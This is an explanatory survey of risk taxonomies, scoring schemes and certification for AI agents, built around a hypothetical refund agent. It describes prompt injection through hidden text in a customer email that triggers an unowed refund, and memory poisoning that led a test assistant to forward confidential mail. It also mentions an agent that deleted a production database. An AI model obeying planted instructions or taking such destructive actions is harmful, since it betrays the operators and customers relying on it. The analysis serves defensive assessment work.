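# Risk taxonomies and certification metrics for autonomous AI agents

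## What is being classified, measured and certified

An AI agent is usually defined as a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools to pursue a goal. While a chatbot returns text, an agent can also search a database, send an email, change a file or move money. Companies, standards bodies and governments have responded with risk taxonomies (ordered lists of the ways a system can cause harm), metrics (defined procedures that turn observations of an agent into a number) and certifications (statements by a body other than the maker that a product or an organisation meets certain requirements). Certification depends on the other two, because an auditor cannot certify anything until someone has decided which harms to look for and how to count them.

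### A refund agent and its parts

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle its customer-service inbox. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent into components, and the shop's agent has most of them. Its model is a general-purpose language model that the shop rents from a large developer. Its instructions are two pages of plain English on refund policy and when to pass a case to a person. It has three tools: one searches the order database, one sends email, and one sends refund requests to the payment provider. Its memory holds short notes on each customer's earlier complaints. Its permissions let it read orders but not edit them, and refund no more than $200 at a time. A human supervisor decides larger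 claims, reads a sample of the agent's log every week and can switch the agent off.

How reliable a limit is depends on where it is enforced. The payment tool rejects any refund above $200, so no wording in an email can get around that limit. The rule that the customer must have a valid claim exists only in the instructions, and the model may misapply it. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through the system where possible, because guardrails in the prompt can fail. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of legal definitions of agentic AI, claims that the system prompt, the tool permissions and the surrounding code strictly bound what an agent does. That is roughly right for permissions and code, but too strong for the prompt. Even the $200 limit applies only to each refund, so it would not prevent ten refunds to the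 same card.

### Why acting differs from answering

A filter can catch a chatbot's harmful text before anyone reads it, but it cannot undo an email or a payment that an agent has already sent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) makes this point but overstates it by applying it to agents' actions in general. IMDA treats reversibility as varying by action. An agent that schedules a meeting can easily reschedule it, while one that writes to outsiders cannot take the message back. The refund agent takes both kinds of action. The shop can probably recover a mistaken $40 by asking the customer to return it, but it cannot recover a home address that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

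Errors also compound. To settle one complaint, the agent might take six steps: read the email, find the order, check the delivery record, apply the policy, pay, and reply. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right 0.98⁶ ≈ 89% of the time, so about one complaint in nine goes wrong somewhere. The independence assumption is doubtful, because an agent that picks the wrong order at step two may carry out the next four steps correctly on that wrong order. A tester who grades each step separately will then count one mistake, even though the customer gets an entirely wrong outcome. If the agent also saves a false note about that customer, the mistake carries over into the next complaint. All of these errors can happen without an attacker. Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which even the safest agent showed tool-related failures 23.9% of the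 time.

Attackers add to the risk because the agent reads text written by strangers. A language model receives its instructions, its notes, the customer's email and the results of its tools as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. For example, suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and adds, in white text on a white background, that head office has approved a $190 refund and nobody needs to check the delivery record. A supervisor who opens the email sees only the complaint, but the model also receives the hidden notice, treats it as policy and calls the refund tool. The payment is under the cap and looks like any other in the log.

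Li and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot with web search is open to the same attack, but there the immediate result is a bad answer. For agents, they cite InjecAgent, another 2024 test, in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent worked 24–47% of the time. Developers have long since replaced the models behind both figures, so the figures are better evidence that the problems exist than of how large they are now.

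Opinions differ on how new the risks of AI agents are. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for comments by the US standards institute, covered attacks through hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective without any tampering. For example, a refund agent scored on customer satisfaction might approve every request. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among the commenters that agents present novel threats and that existing security practice needs adapting. The commenters were self-selected, so their views may not represent the field. IMDA considers the risks familiar, inherited from ordinary software and language models, but thinks they appear differently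 in agents. The two positions are close. Hidden instructions are a known weakness of language models, but they can cause an agent with a refund tool to pay out money.

### From a named risk to a certificate

Seven links connect a worry about the refund agent to a certificate for it.

| Link | What it is | Question it answers | Refund agent (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risk | An entry in a taxonomy, with a definition | What could go wrong? | Hidden text in an email triggers a refund that the shop does not owe |
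| Risk tier | A class that reflects the agent's autonomy, access and possible harm, usually set before testing | How much scrutiny does it need? | Middle tier: it moves money, in small sums |
| Test | A trial in which somebody runs the agent on chosen cases and records what it does | Does it go wrong when somebody tries? | 100 emails with hidden instructions |
| Metric | A defined procedure that turns those records into a number | How often does it go wrong? | Attack success rate, the share of attacks that work: 7% |
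| Severity score | A number or grade for a vulnerability or test finding | How bad is it? | "Medium": $200 at most, but repeatable |
| Requirement | A condition that the agent or the organisation must meet, often a control such as an approval step or a log | What must be in place? | A person approves any second refund to the same card |
| Certificate | A statement by an outside body that the requirements hold | Who vouches for it, and for what? | An auditor's statement about this agent, on a given date |

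A certifier does not have to use every link. An auditor can confirm that the shop has an approval step and issue a certificate on that basis, without sending the agent any poisoned emails.

The results of a risk classification depend on what is put into tiers. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, scored every type of IT request before its own ticketing agent went live. The scores reflected how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos put tasks into tiers, while other schemes might put the whole agent into one. Under Dayos's approach, the refund agent would have no single tier, because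 a question about a late parcel would fall in a lower tier than a $200 payment.

Further along, metric and severity can merge into one figure, and information goes missing. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from Duke University, reproduce a formula by Rabanser and colleagues. A language model acting as judge checks each task for violations of set constraints, such as a ban on exposing personal data. Each task with a violation receives a weight for the worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high. Then

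risk = share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those tasks.

An agent that commits low-severity slips in 8% of tasks gets the same score (0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02) as one that commits high-severity violations in 2% of tasks (0.02 × 1 = 0.02). The score therefore doesn't distinguish a shop whose agent sends a lot of badly worded emails from one whose agent regularly gives away customers' data. The weights are also a judgement, because no test result could establish that a high-severity violation is exactly four times as bad as a low-severity one.

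### Model, agent and organisation

A certifier can examine the model, the deployed agent or the organisation that runs it, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

Suppose the developer of the shop's model finds that it obeys hidden instructions in 1% of attempts. The shop then adds its own instructions, which tell the model to be generous with upset customers, and connects it to a payment tool. The 1% figure no longer describes the system the shop is running, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Conversely, a model that is easily tricked may do little damage inside an agent that can only refund the card used for the purchase, and only once per order. A test of the model alone covers only the first of the three groups of controls in NIST's request for information: those on the model (training it to resist injection), those on the agent system (restricting its tools or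 data), and those that rely on human oversight (approval of consequential actions).

Buyers may nonetheless have little to judge an agent by except test results for its underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. It found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. The count is based on public information and correspondence with developers, so some developers may have unpublished evaluations. Results for the shared models cannot distinguish between the many quite different products built on them.

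An organisation's certificate covers how it manages its agents, such as whether a shop keeps logs, trains its supervisors and has a procedure for incidents. A shop can do all of this and still have an agent that starts refunding parcels that arrived safely after an employee rewords one line of its instructions. An agent can also have excellent test results even if nobody at the shop reads the log.

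The boundaries of a deployed agent can be hard to define. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain threshold. Each could pass its own tests, yet together they could promise a customer a refund and then refuse it. No certificate covers that failure unless someone has tested the two agents together.

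### What counts as an agent

There is also no agreed definition of "agent", as IMDA says. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the most common features of existing definitions. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes a 1999 textbook that already reported much controversy and no universally accepted definition.

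Lassiter and Bent set several current definitions side by side. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use and keep control over how they do the task. In a 2026 article, Jhi and Park describe them as autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. The refund agent meets the first two definitions. It does not meet a strict reading of the third, because it deals only with people and databases.

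The first two definitions differ on slightly changed versions of the shop's system. In a scripted version, the model only sorts each email into a category, and ordinary code then looks up the order and pays or declines by fixed rules. OpenAI's wording plausibly covers this version because the system does the whole job by itself, but Anthropic's does not, because the code determines what happens next. In a draft-only version, the model chooses how to investigate, but a clerk issues every refund. Anthropic's definition probably still applies, while the word "independently" in OpenAI's seems to rule the system out. A framework that adopted Anthropic's definition would therefore leave out the scripted version, even though hidden text in an email could also cause that version to put a complaint in the wrong category and pay out the same $190.

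Bent's own proposal is stricter. An agent must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some record of state between interactions. If a shop wiped its agent's memory after every email as a sensible privacy precaution, the agent might no longer qualify.

Published frameworks differ in which systems they cover. The index by Staufer and colleagues includes only general-purpose agents, so it excludes the refund agent but includes Microsoft Copilot Studio, which a shop might use to build one. NIST limited its request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves and left out ordinary chatbots. The refund agent meets that criterion, but it is doubtful that the draft-only version does. Some governments instead describe agents in mental terms. *Mind The Gap* objects to this and quotes guidance from New South Wales on agents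 that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". The objection matters for certification because an auditor can check whether a system has access to a payment tool but would struggle to check whether it reasons.

The European Union's AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains this as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. An agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, so the refund agent meets that definition, and the scripted version very likely does too.

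## How lists of agent risks are built

Six well-known frameworks show different ways to build a list of agent risks. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, relied on expert consensus for its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. MITRE, a US research non-profit, catalogues attackers' techniques in its ATLAS database. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, published MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent into layers and looks for threats to each. Microsoft based its taxonomy of agent failure modes on the work of its red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere merged earlier lists into the AI Risk Repository. Eticas, an auditing company, built its taxonomy from its audits of AI systems.

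| Framework | Unit it lists | Top-level categories | Who decided | Main evidence | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | A security risk | The ten entries themselves | A core team, contributors and a review board | Expert judgement and examples | New editions |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's technique | The attacker's aims | MITRE, with outside contributors | Case studies of attacks and exercises | Rolling updates |
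| MAESTRO | A threat to part of a system | Seven layers | Security specialists writing for CSA | Reasoning from the system's design | Analysts apply it to new systems |
| Microsoft's failure modes | A way an agent fails | Security or safety, new or already known | Microsoft's red team | Its own attacks on agents | Microsoft's own updates |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk as an earlier document describes it | Seven domains of harm | Academic researchers | 74 earlier frameworks | Numbered versions |
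| Eticas taxonomy | A risk that one test procedure can assess | Ten categories | Eticas's auditors | More than 50 audited systems | Versions that add, promote and retire entries |

### OWASP's ten entries

OWASP (2025) presents the Top 10 as the most critical security risks facing autonomous and agentic systems, and credits more than 100 experts. A core team led the work, outsiders commented on a public draft, and a review board of eleven provided further oversight. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names the board's members, who come from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle, Cisco and elsewhere. People in these jobs know the systems well, but some of their employers sell protection against the listed risks. One member, for example, is the technology chief of Zenity, which sells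 security for agents.

The definitions below condense those in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead. The cases come from the launch announcement.

| Entry | What happens | Named case |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
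| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights it should not have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A poisoned or fake outside component changes the agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted information steers the agent, often in later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
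| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

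A customer's email about a cracked kettle that contains a hidden refund notice is a case of ASI01 (agent goal hijack). If the agent also saves "head office approves this customer's claims" in its notes, ASI06 (memory and context poisoning) applies as well. ASI07 concerns messages between agents, so it hardly matters to a shop that runs only one agent.

OWASP is the best source for the names, because other accounts get them wrong. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) includes "insufficient observability" among the ten, but OWASP's list has no such entry. OWASP's own material is not entirely consistent either. One of Sotiropoulos's slides has "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01 and "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06.

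The experts drew on earlier work. In February 2025 the same OWASP group had published a longer document on threats and mitigations, for which it drew a reference architecture of an agent and worked out threats against it. OWASP also has a second list of ten "core" agent risks, which belongs to AIVSS, a scoring system for agent vulnerabilities. In the AIVSS manual, OWASP describes the Top 10 as largely based on that list.

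### Attackers, layers and red teams

ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each entry is a technique, one thing an attacker does, and MITRE groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, exfiltration (getting data out) or impact. Case studies show techniques in sequence, using real attacks or researchers' exercises. In the kettle case, the hidden text gives the customer initial access, the call to the refund tool is execution, and the lost $190 is the impact. A security team can go through that sequence and ask what would have stopped the attack at each point. ATLAS has no entry for an agent that misreads an order number and refunds the wrong person, because it covers only attacks.

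MAESTRO starts from the system, which it divides into seven layers. The AIVSS manual lists these as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance (which cuts across the others), and the agent ecosystem of outside tools and services. For the shop, these would be the rented model, the order database and memory notes, the code that runs the agent, the server, the log, the permissions, and the email and payment tools. An analyst asks what could go wrong in each layer and how a fault in one could reach another. This can reveal threats that nobody has yet exploited, but it doesn't show how likely they are, and two analysts may identify different threats for the same layer. The method develops mainly through use. In April 2025, two months after CSA published it, Ken Huang and Idan Habler applied it to A2A,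 Google's protocol for messages between agents.

Microsoft's taxonomy, published in April 2025, separates security failures, such as an attacker taking over an agent, from safety failures, such as an agent treating some users worse than others. It also separates failures new to agents from those that language models already had. Microsoft's red team illustrated the taxonomy by attacking an email assistant that had a memory. An email planted a false instruction in the memory, and the assistant later forwarded confidential messages to the attacker. The attack worked about 40% of the time, and more than 80% once the testers had told the assistant to check its memory before replying. These rates come from one attack on one assistant, so they don't show how often memory poisoning happens in use.

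These lists borrow from one another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's threats document, and two leaders of Microsoft's red team later sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's Top 10. OWASP also used MAESTRO to draw up the AIVSS core risks. So if memory poisoning appears on three of the lists, that is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be.

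### Merging old lists, and learning from audits

The MIT AI Risk Repository borrows the most from existing frameworks, by design. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that it contains over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, including government regulations, company policies and academic taxonomies. The repository's researchers sort every risk by cause (whether a human or an AI causes it, whether intentionally, and whether before or after deployment) and by domain. The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

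The researchers kept the wording of their sources, so the same risk can appear many times under different names, and the repository holds fewer than 1,700 distinct risks. How often a risk appears does not measure how dangerous it is, since forty documents may include it only because their authors copied each other. The repository is most useful for checking whether a shorter list has missed something.

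Eticas aimed for a list that an audit team could work through. Version 3.0.0, of July 2026, has ten categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 active subcategories. Seven of the categories cover concerns that apply to any AI system: fairness, privacy, reliability, governance, security, environmental harm and transparency. The other three are Agentic AI, Autonomy and Agency (for example, people relying too heavily on AI), and Organisational Readiness (whether an organisation has the skills and leadership to use AI responsibly). Eticas splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. The number of subcategories therefore depends on how auditors work, and a new testing method could change it even if agents stayed the same.

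Eticas first lists entries as "emerging" and promotes them to "established" once they have a stable definition, a set of mechanisms and matches to outside frameworks. It added the Agentic AI category, with seven subcategories, as emerging in version 1.1 and promoted it in version 1.2 after a pilot. Eticas has also retired 25 subcategories but keeps their identifiers so that old audit reports remain readable.

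The taxonomy reflects more than fifty systems, across twelve sectors, that clients brought to Eticas. These include risk-scoring tools, government chatbots and facial recognition. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the agent deployments among them as "emerging". They say the taxonomy's structure came out of their practice and is not a neutral division of all risks. They also disclose that Eticas sells audits and keeps part of the material private. Only 32 of the 70 subcategories are public, so when a risk is missing from the public list, an outsider cannot tell whether Eticas overlooked it or has not yet published it.

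### Four principles of organisation

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare their taxonomy with 18 outside frameworks and identify four principles by which such frameworks sort risks.

| Principle | Question | Examples | The $190 kettle refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of harm | What can go wrong? | Eticas, MIT | A security failure that costs the shop money |
| Life-cycle stage | When does the risk surface? | IBM's AI Risk Atlas | In use, when the email arrives |
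| Source of risk | Where does it originate? | China's TC260 framework | In the model, which obeys hidden text, or in an application that pays without a check |
| Ethical principle | Which value is at stake? | OECD's AI principles | Robustness, or accountability for the payment |

Each taxonomy suits a different user. An auditor plans tests by domain of harm, a developer wants to know at which stage to intervene, and governments that disagree on details may still agree on principles. The paper concludes that no single taxonomy serves every purpose. That seems right. In the last column, for example, a reader can't tell from the phrase "in use, when the email arrives" that the harm is a financial loss, so somebody has to translate.

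The frameworks do not always fit the four principles neatly. IBM's groups are input, inference, output, non-technical and agentic, but the last two are not stages. The authors assign only eight of the 18 frameworks to a principle, and OWASP's Top 10 is not one of them. Two of the security frameworks above, ATLAS and MAESTRO, fit none of the four neatly. ATLAS sorts risks by the attacker's aim, and MAESTRO sorts them by part of the system. MAESTRO's approach is close to sorting by source of risk, but it does not assume that a fault started where the analyst found it.

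### Risks, mechanisms and causes

A list can follow one principle and still mix different kinds of thing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate risks (the harms themselves), mechanisms (the concrete ways a harm comes about) and causes (the conditions behind it). They compare this with medicine, which separates a disease from its symptoms and its treatment. For the shop, one risk is paying refunds it does not owe. Two mechanisms are hidden text in an email and a misread delivery record. One cause is that nobody required approval for a second refund to the same card.

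An evaluator who separates harms, mechanisms and causes can measure the harms, probe the mechanisms and recommend changes to the causes. OWASP's AIVSS manual has a list that can be sorted this way. Under "Agentic AI Tool Misuse", it gives many "key risks", including these five.

| "Key risk" | Kind | What an evaluator of the refund agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool squatting: a fake tool poses as a real one | Mechanism | Offer the agent a fake refund tool |
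| Tool output misinterpretation | Mechanism | Return an ambiguous delivery record |
| Use of outdated or vulnerable tools | Cause | Check the versions of the three tools |
| Lack of tool usage monitoring | Cause (a missing control) | Check that the log records every refund |
| No adequate emergency shutdown | Cause (a missing control) | Ask the supervisor to switch the agent off |

None of the five items is a risk in Eticas's sense. The harms, such as leaked data, appear only in their descriptions. A shop that treated the items as five separate risks could count one bad refund several times if a fake tool triggered it, no log recorded it and no one could stop the next one.

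A missing log does not fit well under "cause", because it lets wrong payments continue but does not make the agent issue them. The three-way division has no good place for failures of detection, though an auditor can work around this by deciding whether to test or inspect each item.

Sorted the same way, most entries in the Top 10 are mechanisms, such as goal hijack and memory poisoning. Insecure communication between agents is closer to a cause, since it consists of missing safeguards. Rogue Agents is the hardest to classify. In the AIVSS manual, OWASP treats it as a condition that emerges from other failures and does not list it separately among the core risks.

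### Incidents without frequencies

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of the ten entries, "These are not theoretical risks." Their examples support that claim better for some entries than for others. Four of the ten have no named case. For those, Sotiropoulos's slides give scenarios without a date or a victim, such as a finance officer who approves a fraudulent payment because a copilot reports that it has checked the policy. Of the six named cases, four were demonstrations by security researchers: EchoLeak, the GitHub exploit, the AutoGPT attack and the Gemini memory attack. They prove that an attack can work but do not show that criminals had used it. The other two cases went beyond demonstration. Somebody slipped destructive instructions into a release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database.

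The evidence has improved since the launch. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security, which catalogues published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats. One incident fits ASI04 well. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component that dozens of agent frameworks depend on, was available on a public software index for three hours, and users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times.

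Even a large catalogue of incidents does not show how frequent each risk is without a count of the agents or tasks exposed to it. If organisations report ten cases of goal hijack and five of memory poisoning in a year, but a hundred times as many agents read outside text as keep a memory, then memory poisoning is fifty times as frequent per exposed agent. None of the six frameworks is based on a count of exposed agents or tasks. Reporting is also skewed towards security, because a researcher who breaks an email assistant publishes the result, while a shop whose agent refunds the wrong customer corrects the payment without reporting the error.

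Eticas's evidence is also hard to check, because its audits are confidential. The one test it discloses in full used published results for a 2023 language model that leaked email addresses, and did not involve an agent.

### Whether two people would sort a case alike

Frequencies would also require people to agree on what they are counting. Researchers usually test this by having two people sort the same cases separately and correcting their agreement for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

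κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two raters agree on 70 of 100 agent incidents and would have agreed on 25 by chance, their agreement beyond chance is κ = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60, which most researchers would regard as moderate. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report no such test for Eticas. Its auditors match entries to other frameworks by manual review, and the authors call the results tentative.

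Raters are likely to disagree because the definitions overlap. Sotiropoulos defines goal hijack as the manipulation of an agent's natural-language input and tool misuse as the harmful use of legitimate tools, for example through prompt manipulation. Both definitions list leaked data, manipulated outputs and hijacked workflows as results. The kettle email fits both, so one rater might file it under ASI01 because of the hidden text, and another under ASI02 because the money left through the refund tool. OWASP evidently also sees the categories as overlapping, since its table converting the Top 10 into AIVSS core risks gives every entry one primary match and two overlapping ones.

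MIT's causal questions do not settle the case either, because the answers depend on whether the rater treats the hidden text or the payment as the cause. A human wrote the text on purpose, but the AI made the payment and did not intend to defraud the shop.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish causes from mechanisms but apply the distinction inconsistently. They give "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause, and in the next sentence they label "dataset bias" a mechanism, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. People new to the taxonomy will probably be no more consistent without written rules and practice cases.

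### What "top ten" means

OWASP judges its ten risks to be the most critical but doesn't claim they are the most common, and its launch announcement gives no incident counts. Its judgement of importance also varies across its own documents. The AIVSS manual lists its core risks in descending order of "expert-assessed severity", then reports a December 2025 survey of contributors that ranked them differently.

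| Risk | Number in the Top 10 | Place among AIVSS core risks | Contributor survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal manipulation | 1 | 10 | In the top three |
| Tool misuse | 2 | 1 | Upper middle |
| Access and privilege | 3 | 2 | First |
| Cascading failures | 8 | 3 | In the bottom two |

Some of the difference may come from the question asked. Contributors seem to have placed cascading failures low because the damage follows from an earlier failure, but a ranking based only on total damage might place them high. The survey's average scores were also close together, with a gap between the highest and lowest of 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as support for its view that the risks are tightly interdependent, but disagreement among respondents would also produce close averages. If half the respondents rank a risk first and half rank it tenth, its average rank is 5.5, the same as if everyone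 had ranked it in the middle.

OWASP has since tried a firmer method on a related list, its Top 10 for applications built on language models. In announcing the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) reported that contributors had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the first edition to do so. "Excessive Agency", which covers systems with more power to act than they need, rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third. Checking opinion against incidents is better than relying on opinion alone, although OWASP did not state in the announcement how much of the rise came from the incident data and how much from experts who had watched agents spread in the meantime.

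### The case for an incomplete list

Galdon Clavell and colleagues deliberately leave some risks out of their taxonomy. They write that a practitioner's taxonomy should aim for "navigability and bounded scope", because an audit team has limited time and must be able to hold the whole list in mind. They consider MIT's repository too large for planning an audit, and find even the 314 risk types of AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies, burdensome to apply. A typical Eticas audit covers ten to thirty subcategories. They also say that a comprehensive audit involves "five to twelve categories", although the taxonomy has only ten. OWASP makes a similar case for its Top 10, which it offers as a starting point.

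The argument is persuasive for a team deciding where to look first. An auditor with three days for the refund agent will find more by thoroughly testing for hidden instructions, repeated refunds and leaked addresses than by ticking off 1,700 entries. Eticas would also rather admit a gap than claim a weak match, and it directs users elsewhere for copyright and patent questions.

The defence of a short list is weaker when a certifier uses it as the full scope of a certificate. The Top 10 is a security list, but the shop's agent may fail most often without any attacker, by refunding the wrong one of a customer's two orders. Cascading Failures covers faults that spread between agents, and Rogue Agents covers an agent that abandons its purpose, so neither fits a single agent that makes a mistake while trying to do its job. An auditor who tested only the ten entries could find no problems while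 the agent kept refunding the wrong orders.

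## How agents and their failures are given risk scores

Organisations use scores to decide how much scrutiny an agent like the shop's refund agent needs, and which fault to fix first. A list of risks alone is not enough for either decision. Organisations score an agent before testing, based on what it can do, and score a vulnerability or test result by how much harm it could cause. Most of these scores begin as judgements on a scale such as low, medium and high, which somebody then converts to numbers.

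### Degrees of autonomy

Nearly every risk score assigned before testing includes autonomy. The OECD's autonomy scale has four degrees, and OECD (2021) paired each with a human role. The definitions below follow PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press article on the OECD's working paper about agents.

| Action autonomy | Human role | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Human support | The system recommends, and a person decides whether to act |
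| Low | Human in the loop | The system proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves |
| Medium | Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person steps in |
| High | Human out of the loop | The system acts without human involvement |

The refund agent has no single degree of autonomy. It passes a $300 claim to the supervisor for a decision, so its autonomy on that claim is none or low. It pays a $150 refund by itself. The supervisor can switch the agent off, which suggests medium autonomy for these payments. But she reads only a weekly sample of the log and will usually find a bad payment after the money has gone, so the degree is closer to high.

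The OECD's degrees of autonomy describe what an organisation permits an agent to do, while Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. The refund agent and its draft-only version are about equally autonomous by Lassiter and Bent's definition, because the same model investigates complaints in both. They have different OECD degrees because a clerk issues every refund in the draft-only version.

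A system's degree of autonomy does not measure its risk. OECD (2022) rated an example credit-scoring system as medium autonomy, although the system affects people's access to finance and they cannot opt out. A program that posts a shop's opening hours every morning could run at high autonomy and do almost no harm. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* leaves typologies that also cover scale of impact to later work.

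Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, adopt a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, which names each level after the user's role:

1. An operator directs every action.
2. A collaborator plans and acts together with the agent.
3. A consultant gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver gives permission in specified risky situations.
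5. An observer can only monitor.

The refund agent is at level 4 if the supervisor counts as its user, because it needs her approval only for claims above $200. The customer also uses the agent but doesn't approve anything.

### TrustX ARC: twelve ratings and a tier

ARC places an agent in one of three tiers. An assessor rates the agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. ARC's wording leaves room for judgement, so the table shows the lowest and highest ratings an assessor could reasonably defend for the refund agent.

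| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Refund agent | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | Pays up to $200 alone; weekly log check | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | Decides one complaint at a time | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | Chains several steps per complaint | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | Issues refunds, under a cap | 2 | 3 |
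| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | Uses an outside payment provider | 3 | 3 |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | Affects one customer at a time, but deals with the public | 1 | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | Keeps notes on earlier complaints | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | Money is often recoverable, a sent email is not | 2 | 3 |
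| Control authority | Orchestrates fleets of agents | Controls no other agent | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data | Sees names, addresses and orders | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Cross-session or inferential | Accumulates short notes on each customer | 2 | 3 |
| Data egress paths | Multi-tool or external paths | Sends emails and payment requests | 2 | 3 |
| **Total (average)** | | | **23 (1.92)** | **31 (2.58)** |

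An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or has level 5 autonomy on Feng's scale. It goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension and an average below 1.5. An agent at autonomy level 3 or 4 also goes into Tier 2 if it is "borderline" between Tiers 1 and 2, but Liu and colleagues do not define "borderline".

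The refund agent is in Tier 3 on both readings, because even the lenient assessor gives the payment provider and the long-term notes a 3 each. ARC's example controls for that tier are extensive for an agent that refunds kettles: third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and possibly board approval before launch.

In practice, the highest rating determines the tier, and the average has no effect. Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to separate low risk from medium, but an average of 1.5 requires at least one rating above 1, which already rules out Tier 1. This is close to what they want, since they argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Their example is a decision-support system that averages only 1.42 but goes into Tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

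The rubric is hard to apply consistently, even for its creators. Liu and colleagues publish illustrative ratings for seven types of agent. They give transaction agents a 1 for action authority, the rating for read-only or advisory systems, although these agents make payments. That puts transaction agents in Tier 2, whereas the rubric's wording would put them in Tier 3. They place "autonomous agents" in Tier 3 and give customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently as an example. The refund agent belongs to both types, so it could fall in either tier. Liu and colleagues do tell users to score the specific system and not to infer a tier from its type.

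### The Degree of Autonomy score

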